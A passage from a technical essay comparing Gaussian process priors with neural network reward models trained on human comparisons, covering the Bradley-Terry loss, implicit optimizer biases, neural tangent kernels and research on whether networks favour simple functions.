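Van Zanten and van der Vaart (2008), in *Rates of contraction of posterior distributions based on Gaussian process priors*, showed that the speed at which the posterior closes in on the truth depends on the prior's small-ball probability and on where the true function lies relative to the space of functions that the kernel generates. The small-ball probability is the chance that a random draw from the prior stays within a small distance of zero throughout. Van der Vaart and van Zanten (2011), in *Information Rates of Nonparametric Gaussian Process Methods*, found that with squared-exponential kernels and the rougher Matérn family, the error tends to zero for every continuous function, but at a rate that depends on the match between prior and truth. For good performance, the prior should be about as smooth as the function. These results are about learning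 a function from measurements of it, and an expert who never goes near the edge of the road supplies no measurements there.

So a GP replaces the universal prior's preference for short programs with a preference for smoothness in the chosen features. The two priors can give very different weights to the same reward. The rule for binary world, "count the blue cells, +1 for four and −1 for five", is a very short program, so a universal prior would give it a lot of weight, but a squared-exponential kernel on the nine colours gives it hardly any. Conversely, a typical smooth curve drawn from a GP has no short description, because a program would have to specify the height of each bump.

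Which preference suits human values better depends on the case. Comfort in a car probably varies smoothly with acceleration, but rules and promises tend to have sharp boundaries, like the limit near a police vehicle.

Computing time is a weaker objection to GPs than it used to be. Li and Burdick (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces via Function Approximation*, compared GP and neural-network versions of one IRL method. At 9,025 states, a training step took 12.4 seconds with the GP and 3.3 with the network, a difference they attributed to matrix inversion. The older MaxEnt method took almost six hours per step because it had to solve the whole planning problem each time. They were more concerned that the GP's results depended on which supporting points they picked, and that there is no general method for picking them. For their largest problem, 80,000 states describing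 the movements of patients with spinal injuries, they used only the network.

For language models, an exact GP on Gao and colleagues' 100,000 labelled pairs would need a covariance matrix for up to 200,000 responses, which takes about 320 gigabytes in double precision. That is awkward but feasible, and inducing points would shrink it. The main obstacle is that nobody has a short list of text features in which closeness implies similar reward. "Take these tablets with alcohol" and "Never take these tablets with alcohol" differ by one word but should get very different rewards. A GP can use features that a neural network has learned, and methods that make only the network's last layer Bayesian do this in effect, but then the network's training determines which responses count as close.

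## The case for a large network fitted to comparisons

A neural network learns its own features, so nobody has to decide in advance which responses count as similar. This avoids the main obstacle to using Gaussian processes on text. A network also takes the same time to score a response regardless of how much data it was trained on, while the time needed to fit an exact GP grows with the cube of the number of training examples.

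Another common argument for networks is that they can represent almost any reward, which is also true of GPs with a squared-exponential kernel. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite the result that a large enough two-layer network is a universal approximator. Sums of squared-exponential bumps are universal approximators too. The two methods differ in which rewards they reach from a realistic amount of data. For a GP this depends on the kernel, which anyone can read, while for a network it depends on training details that engineers usually pick for speed and accuracy, without considering what they imply about human preferences.

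### From demonstrations to comparisons

Wulfmeier and colleagues kept GPIRL's maximum-entropy observation model and replaced the Gaussian process with a network. In each round of training, the network computes a reward for every state, and a planner finds the noisy-optimal policy for those rewards. The program then works out how often that policy would visit each state, $\mathbb E[\mu(s)]$, and compares this with the expert's visits, $\mu_D(s)$. The gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the network's weights $\theta$ is

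$$\sum_s\big(\mu_D(s)-\mathbb E[\mu(s)]\big)\,\frac{\partial r_\theta(s)}{\partial\theta}$$

If the expert visited a state 3 times and the current reward predicts 1.2 visits, the difference is +1.8 and the update raises the reward there.

On objectworld, the network needed more demonstrations than GPIRL to reach the same performance, and it overfitted slightly more when the researchers added irrelevant colours. On binary world, where a cell's reward depends on the number of blue cells among nine, the network did much better. GPIRL's reward was too smooth, and it was inaccurate for colour patterns that the demonstrations didn't contain. The rule is easy for a network to express. If $n$ is the number of blue cells and $[z]_+$ means $z$ when positive and zero otherwise, the reward is exactly

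$$[n-3]_+-3[n-4]_++3[n-5]_+-[n-6]_+$$

which takes four hidden units, each adding up the nine colours. Wulfmeier and colleagues also removed the hand-made features and gave a deeper network the raw grid. It needed still more data, but its performance approached that of the version with ideal features.

This method has to solve a planning problem in every round, which requires a model of the environment. Learning from comparisons avoids this because the learner only has to score the two options. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano and colleagues trained reward networks on comparisons between clips of one to two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds per answer. Human feedback covered less than 1 per cent of the program's experience, and about an hour of it was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The researchers also changed the observation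 model to assume that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, so the predicted probability of an answer never falls below 5 per cent. This limits how much one careless click can distort the reward.

### The current recipe

Those networks learned only from their own task. Developers of language models instead start from a network already trained on a large part of the internet.

1. They take a pretrained language model. For *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), Nvidia's researchers used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model with 72 billion parameters.
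2. They replace its output layer. A language model normally ends in a layer that scores every possible next token (a word or part of one). As Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain in *WorldPM*, the new layer is a linear function that maps the hidden state at the last token, a list of numbers, to a single number. This number is the reward $r_\theta(x,y)$ of response $y$ to prompt $x$.
3. They minimize the pairwise logistic loss, which is the negative log-probability of the human answers under the Bradley-Terry rule. With $y^+$ for the preferred response, $y^-$ for the rejected one and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, the loss on one pair is $-\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+)-r_\theta(x,y^-)\big)$.
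4. They use the score to pick the best of $n$ responses, or as the reward in reinforcement learning.

Nvidia's researchers made one pass through 82,000 pairs in batches of 256, or about 320 updates. The loss in step 3 is still standard. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), for example, defines reward modelling with it. Aouad and colleagues built the proxies for their overoptimization experiments the same way, from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

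Suppose the network scores the preferred response 0.2 and the rejected one 1.0. The predicted probability of the human's answer is then $P=\sigma(-0.8)=0.31$. The slope of the loss is $-(1-P)$ for the preferred score and $+(1-P)$ for the rejected one, so a step of gradient descent raises the preferred score and lowers the rejected one by the same amount. If the scores could move independently, steps of size 0.5 would give the following.

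| Steps | Preferred score | Rejected score | Probability of the answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

Every probability and loss in the table would be the same if the scores had started at 100.2 and 101.0. Christiano and colleagues therefore shifted their rewards to have a mean of zero. GRPO, the most common reinforcement learning method for this purpose, includes this shift. It samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 1, 1, 3 and 3 and scores of 101, 101, 103 and 103 both become −1, −1, +1 and +1.

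The loss also doesn't determine how large the scores should be if the network can fit every answer. Doubling the gap on a correctly ordered pair from 2 to 4 cuts the loss from 0.127 to 0.018, and larger gaps keep reducing it. Training therefore has no natural end, and developers stop it early. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a single pass through the data because reward models overfit very fast. It considers 68 to 75 per cent accuracy on held-out pairs good, and warns that higher accuracy often means the network has learned quirks of the annotation. Nvidia's researchers tried longer training and also found one pass best.

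### What tens of millions of pairs add

Chu and Ghahramani's chemistry dataset had 100 training pairs. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million pairs and trained on a curated 26 million, using only the plain logistic loss. Their 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8 per cent on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model in their comparison had 70 billion parameters and averaged 73.8 per cent.

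This result depended on curation as well as volume. In a test with an earlier version of the data, adding 12 million uncurated pairs failed to improve on the model the researchers started from, while about 290,000 curated pairs were enough to beat the older 70-billion-parameter model. People began the curation by checking answers using search engines and other tools. Language models then labelled more pairs, using similar human-checked examples as a guide, and the last and largest stage involved no people. So a reward model of this size learns mostly from other models' estimates of human preferences, and adding more pairs won't remove any error those estimates share.

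More data also helps with some judgements and not with others. Wang and colleagues made 15 million pairs from votes on the StackExchange question-and-answer sites and trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. As the data grew, the models steadily improved at spotting planted errors and answers that were well written but irrelevant. Mainly the larger models improved on questions with a known right answer, and there was no trend on tests of subjective preference. Wang and colleagues suspect the tests are at fault, because some of them favour longer or richer responses, while the models became more neutral about style as they grew. If that's right, the flat results are only weak evidence against the models, but nobody has a clean measure of progress on subjective preference, where a learned reward is most needed because no answer key exists.

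A reward model's accuracy on benchmarks is an imperfect guide to how well aligned the resulting policy will be. Nvidia's researchers found that reward models with low scores on RewardBench, the standard test, usually led to poorly aligned policies, but the one with the highest score didn't necessarily produce the best-aligned policy.

Some developers have since given up the single-number output layer. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), Nvidia's researchers used a generative reward model, a language model that writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two responses before scoring them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several papers as showing that such models generalize better than Bradley-Terry ones, but the evidence is mixed. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), single-number models performed better at 7 to 8 billion parameters but gained little up to 70 billion,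 while generative ones improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion. Liu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter single-number model beat the generative models they compared it with. The mathematics below applies to single-number models.

### Where the unwritten preferences enter

Suppose that in every training pair, one response is both one unit more accurate and one unit longer than the other. People choose it 88 per cent of the time, which under the Bradley-Terry rule means a reward gap of 2. Any reward of the form $a\cdot\text{accuracy}+b\cdot\text{length}$ with $a+b=2$ fits these choices equally well. The table shows which of these rewards training finds. The last column gives the score of a response that is one unit more accurate minus the score of one that is one unit longer, a comparison that never occurs in the data.

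| Training | $a$ | $b$ | Accurate minus long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from $a=b=0$ | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Gradient descent from $a=1.5$, $b=-0.5$ | 2.0 | 0.0 | +2.0 |
| Length in units a third as large, from zero | 0.2 | 1.8 | −1.6 |
| The same with the Adam optimizer | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.0 |

Gradient descent moves both weights equally here, so the difference between them at initialization never goes away. In the third row, length takes values three times as large. Its weight then moves three times as fast, and each unit of weight has three times the effect, so length gets nine times the credit. In a deep network, the architecture and starting weights similarly set the scale of the internal features. Adam rescales the step for each weight separately, so the two weights move equally and length gets only three times the credit. Nvidia's researchers used AdamW, a variant with weight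 decay.

Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero, and in the second row it would slowly erode accuracy's head start. Wulfmeier and colleagues write it as $\log P(\theta)$, a log prior over the weights, but it is hard to tell which rewards that prior favours. The strength of the decay needn't express a belief either. Christiano and colleagues adjusted it during training to keep the loss on held-out answers between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

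Early stopping has a similar effect, because a network trained for few steps stays near its starting weights. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) describes the number of steps as inversely related to the strength of an explicit penalty.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits the changes more directly by freezing each large weight matrix and learning a correction that is the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a correction of rank 8 has 65,536 adjustable numbers instead of about 16.8 million. LoRA therefore cannot learn rewards that require a more complicated change to the network.

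The order of the data matters too, because in a single pass each pair contributes one update, computed with the network's current weights. If the step size shrinks during training, later pairs also count for less. The effect may be small. Liu and colleagues saw no change in final performance when they switched from a shrinking step size to a constant one and used much larger batches, although benchmark averages could miss differences on unusual responses.

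Whether these choices together amount to a preference for simple functions is a separate question. In the example, some of them favor accuracy over length and others don't.

### One reward function, with no error bars

Training returns a single row of that table. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin's *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes the result as a point estimate that gives "no notion of uncertainty about the learned preferences". *RewardUQ* (2026) criticizes the standard method for the same reason, and notes that people can label only a small sample of natural language.

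A Bayesian learner would keep all the rewards that fit the comparisons. Give $a$ and $b$ independent Gaussian priors with mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose there are enough comparisons to fix $a+b$ at 2. The comparisons don't constrain $a-b$, which keeps its prior mean of 0 and standard deviation of $\sqrt2$, about 1.4. The learner would therefore predict a gap of 0 ± 1.4 between the accurate response and the long one. A network trained as in the third row would predict a gap of −1.6, and its output would not show that the comparisons left the gap undetermined.

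### How a network becomes a Gaussian process

The Bayesian learner in that example is a Gaussian process. More generally, let $\phi(x)$ be the list of features that reaches a network's output layer, with everything before that layer frozen. The reward is $r(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)$. If the weights $w$ have independent Gaussian priors with mean zero and variance $1/\alpha$, the rewards at any set of inputs are weighted sums of the same Gaussian variables, so they are jointly Gaussian and form a GP with the kernel

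$$k(x,x')=\frac{\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')}{\alpha}$$

For example, with $\alpha=1$, the features (1, 2) and (2, 1) give a covariance of 4, while (1, 2) and (2, −1) give zero, so learning one reward has no effect on the other. *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses this construction with a language model's embeddings as the features. In training, minimizing the logistic loss with a penalty of $\frac{\alpha}{2}\|w\|^2$ on the output layer finds the most probable reward function under this GP.

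This approach also needs much less computation than an ordinary GP, because its matrices grow with the number of features instead of the number of responses. With 4,096 features, the covariance matrix of the weights takes about 134 megabytes, while an ordinary GP's covariance matrix for 200,000 responses takes 320 gigabytes. Cercola and colleagues used a network with a Bayesian last layer to minimize a standard test function from comparisons alone, and compared it with a conventional GP method. With ten input dimensions, the GP method ran out of memory after 650 comparisons, while the network completed all 4,000, and with 50 dimensions only the network could run.

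A GP of this kind gives zero probability to any reward that isn't a linear function of the features. If "Take these tablets with alcohol" and "Never take these tablets with alcohol" have the same features, the GP will give them the same reward, no matter how much data it is fitted to.

The second link between the methods concerns whole networks. Radford Neal found in the 1990s that a network with one hidden layer and random weights approaches a GP as the layer gets wider. The output is a sum of one term per hidden unit:

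$$r(x)=b+\sum_{j=1}^{N}W_j\,h_j(x)$$

Here $h_j(x)$ is the activity of hidden unit $j$. The weights $W_j$ have variance $\sigma_w^2/N$, so that the sum stays the same size as $N$ grows, and the bias $b$ has variance $\sigma_b^2$. The terms are independent and have the same distribution, so by the central limit theorem their sum becomes Gaussian. The same holds jointly for several inputs, which again makes a GP, with kernel

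$$K(x,x')=\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb E\big[h(x)\,h(x')\big]$$

*Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) extended this result to deep networks by letting each layer become infinitely wide in turn. A fixed formula then gives each layer's kernel from the previous layer's. *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing* (2019) generalized the result to standard architectures.

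For a very wide network with random weights, the architecture determines a kernel that one can calculate. If the hidden units output $[z]_+$ and there are no biases, the rewards of two inputs at right angles have a correlation of 0.32 with one hidden layer, 0.49 with two and 0.60 with three. An engineer who adds layers is therefore also assuming that unrelated inputs have more similar rewards. In image-recognition tests, Lee, Bahri and colleagues found that the accuracy of trained networks approached that of the matching GP as the networks got wider.

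### Where the correspondence breaks down

Neal's result describes a network before training. Gradient descent on all the layers brings in a different kernel, as *The role of a layer in deep neural networks* (2019) notes. This is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how far two inputs depend on the same weights:

$$k_\theta(x,x')=\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x')$$

It determines how one comparison affects the scores of other responses. After a small step of size $\eta$ on the pair $(y^+,y^-)$, the score of any other response $y$ changes by approximately

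$$\eta\,(1-P)\,\big[k_\theta(y,y^+)-k_\theta(y,y^-)\big]$$

With $\eta=0.5$ and $P=0.31$ as before, a response whose kernel value is 0.8 with the preferred response and 0.3 with the rejected one gains about 0.17 in reward. This formula holds for any differentiable network. In an infinitely wide network, the kernel stays constant during training, so training amounts to fitting a model with a fixed kernel to the data.

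A finite network's kernel can change during training, and it must change for the network to learn features. For example, the reward $r=u\,v\,x$, with weights $u$ and $v$, has the tangent kernel $(u^2+v^2)\,x\,x'$. If both weights start at 0.1 and training raises the slope $uv$ from 0.01 to 1, both weights end at 1 and the kernel grows by a factor of 100. A feature that begins to explain the answers therefore gains influence over later updates, which can't happen with a fixed kernel. This is how a network can learn that the number of blue cells matters in binary world. But because the kernel changes, the final kernel depends on the data and can't serve as a prior, and the initial kernel no longer predicts how training will proceed.

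Fine-tuning a language model may be closer to the fixed-kernel case, because the features are already good and the weights move little. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) tested 14 language tasks and found that fine-tuning often behaved like a fixed kernel when the task was phrased as filling in a missing word. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues point out that fine-tuning doesn't always behave this way. They proved a bound on the gap between a fine-tuned model and its fixed-kernel approximation when training penalizes moving away from the pretrained weights. Too strong a penalty made the fine-tuned model worse. Their proof also assumes a squared-error loss, while reward models use a logistic loss.

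If the approximation holds for a reward model, training it is close to fitting a GP whose kernel was fixed by pretraining, and researchers could in principle compute and examine that kernel. If the approximation fails, no formula describes the prior, and the only way to find out which rewards the network tends to learn is to train it and examine the results.

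## The case that networks already favour simple functions, and the objections

Researchers can measure a network's prior on small tasks even if no formula describes it. They give the network random weights, record which function it computes, and repeat this many times. The physicist Ard Louis's group at Oxford has run such experiments since 2018 and concluded that networks strongly favour simple functions. If that holds for reward models, they already have something like the universal prior's preference for short programs, without extra effort. Critics doubt that favouring simple functions is the same as favouring short programs, and a simple reward can also be the wrong one.

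### Counting the functions that random weights produce

Draw a network's weights $\theta$ at random, as engineers do before training, and let $N_\theta$ be the function that the network then computes. The prior probability of a function $f$ is

$$P(f)=\Pr_\theta\big[N_\theta=f\big]$$

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, estimated how likely random weights are to produce each function in a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one yes-or-no output. Such a network has 128 possible inputs, so there are $2^{128}$ possible functions, or about $3\times10^{38}$. They drew up to ten billion sets of weights. If every function were equally likely, they would almost certainly not have seen any function twice. Instead, a few functions kept coming up, and a function's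 frequency was roughly inversely proportional to its rank. On the curve they fitted, the most common function has a probability of about 1.1 per cent and the thousandth about 0.001 per cent. If the curve is extended to all $2^{128}$ functions, their probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, though ten billion samples can directly show only about ten of them.

The common functions were simple. As a measure of complexity, Valle Pérez and colleagues used a method from file compression, named after Lempel and Ziv, that scans the 128 outputs and counts how often a new pattern appears. A list that alternates between 0 and 1 scores low, and a random list scores high. The score is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, $K(f)$, which is the length of the shortest program that computes $f$ and which no program can calculate in general. If $\tilde K(f)$ is the estimate, the probabilities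 should obey

$$P(f)\le 2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the network but not on $f$. With $a=1$, ten extra bits of complexity lower the ceiling by a factor of about 1,000, the same rate at which a universal prior discounts longer programs.

The bound comes from a general result about maps that turn random inputs into outputs, which also applies to how RNA sequences fold into shapes. For the result to apply, the map must have a short description, and many inputs must lead to the same output. Neural networks meet both conditions, since an architecture has a short description and many settings of the weights compute the same function. But Valle Pérez and colleagues concede that the argument doesn't prove that a map is biased, only that any bias will follow the bound. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with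 low entropy*, add that the rigorous proof covers only the true Kolmogorov complexity, and only when it is large. Nobody fully understands why the bound works so well with computable estimates on small systems.

In the same paper, Mingard and colleagues prove that the bias exists in the simplest possible network, a perceptron, which adds up its weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the sum is positive. Take two inputs and weights of size 1 and 2, with random signs. The four possible inputs are 00, 01, 10 and 11. With both weights positive, three of them give a positive sum. With signs (−, +) two do, with (+, −) one does, and with both weights negative none does. Each choice of signs gives a different count of positive sums, and the four counts are equally likely. They prove that all counts are equally likely for any number of inputs if the weights' distribution is symmetric. With seven inputs,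 each count from 0 to 127 has a probability of 1/128. Only one function outputs 0 everywhere, so it gets the full 1/128. The perceptron can compute seven functions that output 1 exactly once, and these share 1/128 between them. Far more functions have a count near the middle, so each gets a much smaller share.

### Weakening the bias on purpose

Networks favour simple functions and also perform well on new data, but the first fact might not explain the second. To test whether it does, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, varied the strength of the bias while keeping the task fixed. They used the seven-input task again, with a ten-layer network whose units apply the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve. They changed the bias by changing $\sigma_w$, the standard deviation of the Gaussian from which they drew the starting weights. When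 $\sigma_w$ is large, such a network becomes chaotic, meaning that similar inputs end up with unrelated outputs after many layers. The preprint, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, shows that in the limit of infinite depth and very large $\sigma_w$ the bias disappears and every function is equally likely.

They trained networks with $\sigma_w=1$ and $\sigma_w=8$ on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. About $2\times10^{19}$ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that chose among them at random did no better than chance. The networks with $\sigma_w=1$ made far fewer errors than those with $\sigma_w=8$ on simple targets, but both did badly on very complex ones.

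Mingard and colleagues estimate that even with $\sigma_w=8$, the simplest functions were $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average one. This bias was too weak to offset the growth in the number of functions, which scales as $2^K$ with complexity $K$. The table compares functions of 20 bits with functions of 120 bits, assuming that a single function's probability falls as $2^{-\alpha K}$.

| $\alpha$ | How many times less likely one 120-bit function is | How many times more likely the 120-bit functions are as a group |
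|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^{30}$ | 1 |
| 0.9 | $10^{27}$ | 1,000 |
| 0 | 1 | $10^{30}$ |

At $\alpha=1$ the two effects cancel, and a random network is as likely to be simple as complex. At $\alpha=0.9$ it is a thousand times as likely to fall in the complex group as in the simple one. The measured prior over complexity was nearly flat for $\sigma_w=1$ and heavily weighted towards complex functions for $\sigma_w=8$.

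Mingard and colleagues also tested the effect of the prior separately from that of the hypothesis class. They discarded every learned function above some maximum complexity, then raised the maximum. Allowing functions more complex than the target hardly changed the error of the strongly biased network, but the random learner's error grew steadily. A wide class of rewards therefore does little harm if the prior is concentrated in the right part of it, and the argument for large reward models depends on this.

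Networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs also made more errors as $\sigma_w$ or the number of layers increased. When the researchers corrupted 25 or 50 per cent of the training labels for the digits, the advantage of the strongly biased network shrank. Human comparisons are noisy too, so a reward model may benefit less from this bias than a classifier with clean labels.

### Whether training keeps the bias

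$P(f)$ describes a network before training. Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights on small random batches of data, picks roughly uniformly among the weights that fit the training set $S$. Training would then be Bayesian. It would give zero probability to functions that make an error on $S$ and probability $P(f)/P(S)$ to each of the others, where $P(S)$ is the chance that a random network fits all of $S$.

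A known theorem then limits the error on new data. With $m$ training examples and a chance $q$ that the bound fails, the expected error $\epsilon$ satisfies

$$-\ln(1-\epsilon)\le\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(S)}+\ln\frac{2m}{q}}{m-1}$$

With 1,000 examples with yes-or-no labels and a $q$ of 5 per cent, if all functions are equally likely, $P(S)=2^{-1000}$ and the bound is a useless 51 per cent. If the network's bias raises $P(S)$ to $e^{-200}$, the bound falls to 19 per cent. $e^{-200}$ is only about $10^{-87}$, so a prior can be useful even if a random draw from it would almost never fit the data. But the theorem covers only new examples from the same source as the training examples, and optimizing a reward moves the policy towards responses from a different source.

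To check the assumption about SGD, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, trained a network with two wide hidden layers to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. They trained it a million times on 10,000 images, starting from different random weights each time. After each run, they recorded the network's answers on 100 test images and treated each distinct set of answers as a function. For the Bayesian comparison, they drew a million samples from the posterior of the Gaussian process that matches an infinitely wide network.

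Of about $10^{30}$ possible sets of answers, or functions, the same few tens accounted for 90 per cent of the probability under both SGD and Bayesian sampling. The two methods usually gave these functions probabilities within a factor of ten of each other. The two samples shared 913 functions, which made up 97.7 per cent of the SGD runs and 99.96 per cent of the Bayesian draws. The average error was 1.88 per cent for SGD and 1.61 per cent for the Gaussian process. Other optimizers, convolutional networks on pictures of clothing and a recurrent network on film reviews gave similar but often looser agreement, which the researchers attributed partly to an approximation in their Bayesian calculation.

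This experiment weakens the contrast between Gaussian processes and networks, because the Gaussian process used no gradient descent and still found nearly the same functions. For these tasks, most of the bias comes from the architecture, and a kernel captures it. The neural tangent kernel did less well, since functions that made up 34 per cent of the SGD runs never appeared in ten million samples from it.

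The agreement is also hard to check where it matters most for rewards. SGD almost never produces the functions with many errors, so nobody can estimate their probabilities by counting. Mingard and colleagues conjecture that SGD gives these functions the same tiny probabilities as the Bayesian posterior does. They also define a function only by its behaviour on the 100 test images, so two networks that count as the same function could disagree completely about an unusual image. This matters because best-of-$n$ searches for unusual responses.

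Later work supports the agreement on small tasks but limits how far it extends to large ones. In the 2025 paper, Mingard and colleagues multiplied the prior over complexity by a likelihood to predict how complex the functions found by SGD would be. The predictions followed the main trends as the training set grew. Mingard and colleagues also say that SGD probably lets networks learn features, which a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel can't do. They attribute much of the recent progress of models such as GPT-4 to biases from the optimizer, on top of the simplicity bias of random weights. Reward models are fine-tuned versions of such models, so $P(f)$ for random weights describes at most part of their prior.

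### Small weights and short programs

A different argument for the simplicity bias starts from weight decay. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that the smallest weights with which a certain kind of network can compute a function depend on the length of the shortest program for it. The network is a looped transformer, which applies the same block repeatedly to a growing text, and every weight is a multiple of a fixed step $\delta$. As $K(f)$ grows,

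$$\min_{N_\theta=f}\frac{\sum_i|\theta_i|^p}{\delta^p}\;\sim\;\frac{K(f)}{\log_2K(f)}$$

The sign $\sim$ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1. The power $p$ can be any number from 1 up, and $p=2$ corresponds to ordinary weight decay. If every nonzero weight is $\delta$ or $-\delta$, the left side is the number of nonzero weights.

The proof converts networks into programs and programs into networks. It converts a network into a program by deleting the unused units, listing the position and value of each nonzero weight, and adding a fixed routine that runs the network from this list. With $N$ nonzero weights, each position takes about $\log_2N$ bits, so the program has about $N\log_2N$ bits. A network with 1,000 nonzero weights becomes a program of about 10,000 bits, plus smaller terms. No program for $f$ is shorter than $K(f)$, so a network with too few nonzero weights can't compute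 $f$.

In the other direction, we can store the bits of the shortest program for $f$ in a large matrix by choosing which entries are nonzero. A nonzero entry can carry many bits because it could have been in many places. A small circuit reads the matrix one entry at a time and copies the program into the network's working text. A second part of the network, whose size doesn't depend on $f$, then runs the program.

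The two sides approach each other slowly as programs get longer. For a program of a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 nonzero weights, but the matrix in Musat's proof has about 375,000. At a trillion bits, the matrix still has about twice as many as the formula gives. So the theorem describes a trend for very complex functions and is little help in predicting which of two fairly simple rewards a network will learn.

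The theorem implies that, with the right strength of weight decay, the best solution to the usual training objective compresses the data about as well as the most probable hypothesis under the universal prior. The right strength depends on the length of that hypothesis, which nobody can compute in general.

Musat states two relevant limits. The theorem covers only global optima, the best possible weights, and training may not find them. There is no reason to think that one short pass of training from pretrained weights produces the smallest network for the resulting reward. Reward models with a single-number output also don't loop. Generative reward models come closer because they can write intermediate text, and Musat cites proofs that transformers can run any program if allowed to do this.

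The other limit is that an ordinary distribution over weights appears unlikely to produce a universal prior over programs, according to Musat's preliminary analysis. Suppose we draw every weight independently from the same distribution and let the network grow. If the expected number of nonzero weights grows without bound, networks with small weights become vanishingly rare. If it stays finite, almost every network is too sparse to produce any output. Musat leaves open whether the dense case could still yield a reasonable prior over programs. As things stand, the theorem supports a link between small weights and short programs at the optimum, but not treating the random networks of the Oxford experiments as draws from a universal prior.

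### Whether "simple" is more than a label

Sterkenburg objects to the comparison with Solomonoff's prior and cites the 2025 paper as an example of it. Any prior can be described as a preference for simplicity. If a learner gives a hypothesis weight $w$, we can assign it a description of $-\log_2w$ bits, and the learner then favours short descriptions by construction. For example, if a learner gave half its weight to the reward "longer is better", that reward would have a one-bit description.

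Approximating Solomonoff's prior is just as easy. Practical approximations limit the running time of the programs they include. For any computable learner, someone can design a programming language in which the only program that runs within the limit is that learner. That learner then counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, however badly it predicts. By Putnam's argument, no learner that runs on a computer has the guarantee that made Solomonoff's prior attractive. Sterkenburg calls the match between networks and a compression algorithm "interesting and possibly significant", but says that calling the network's prior a proxy for the universal one isn't very useful or even meaningful. It is more useful to find out which assumptions are built into a network and which data they suit.

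The Oxford group has a good reply to the first point, which is that they didn't choose their measure of simplicity to fit the network. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that $P(f)$ also falls as the shortest logical formula for a function gets longer, and as the function's output becomes easier to change by either of two measures. The experiments could also have failed, because the networks might have performed just as well when the researchers weakened the bias.

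They also accept that no bias is best for every target. In the seven-input task, every learner gets half of the unseen answers right on average across all $2^{128}$ targets. But about half of those targets have the maximum complexity, so anyone who expects the target to be even a little simpler than that has a reason to use a simplicity bias. The 2023 preprint says that more work is needed to show whether the link with Solomonoff is "superficial or profound", which is close to conceding Sterkenburg's point about the label.

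For rewards, it also matters that a universal prior guarantees every computable function a weight of about $2^{-K(f)}$, while the bound on $P(f)$ is only an upper limit. The bound prevents complex functions from having high probability, but it allows a simple function to have almost none. Valle Pérez and colleagues note that the functions produced by random weights usually lie near the bound, but this observation doesn't cover the functions that random weights seldom produce.

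Parity, which outputs 1 if the number of ones in the input is odd, is a very short program, yet Mingard and colleagues report in the preprint that networks can do worse than chance on it. Flipping any one input flips the correct answer, so a learner that gives similar inputs similar answers will tend to be wrong. Their network can represent parity, so the problem is that it gives parity too little weight. They also note that functions whose outputs seldom change when one input changes tend to have a high $P(f)$. At least on these tasks, the network's bias towards simplicity looks partly like a Gaussian process's bias towards smoothness. A reward that depends on an exact rule could therefore be hard for a network to learn even if it is simple to state.

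The evidence supports the claim that standard networks favour functions that are simple by several measures, and that this preference helps on many tasks. But it doesn't give reward models the universal prior's protection against leaving out the true reward.

### Simple rewards that are wrong

Comparisons between responses are also yes-or-no data, so in principle researchers could repeat the Oxford experiment on reward models. They would train many thousands of them and count how often each set of answers to 100 held-out comparisons appears. This would take a lot of compute, and the theory would need changes because it describes networks that fit every training label, while developers usually stop training reward models well before that point.

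If the bias does carry over, it could favour the wrong reward. "Longer is better" is a much shorter rule than "more helpful is better", and the two often agree, because a thorough answer tends to be longer than a careless one. Suppose that a program for helpfulness needs 10,000 bits more than one for length. That is about 1,250 characters, less than a page of text and surely too little. Suppose also that helpfulness predicts people's choices correctly 75 per cent of the time and length 65 per cent, and that both rewards are scaled to state these probabilities. Each comparison then favours helpfulness by an average of

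$$H(0.65)-H(0.75)\approx0.934-0.811\approx0.12\text{ bits}$$

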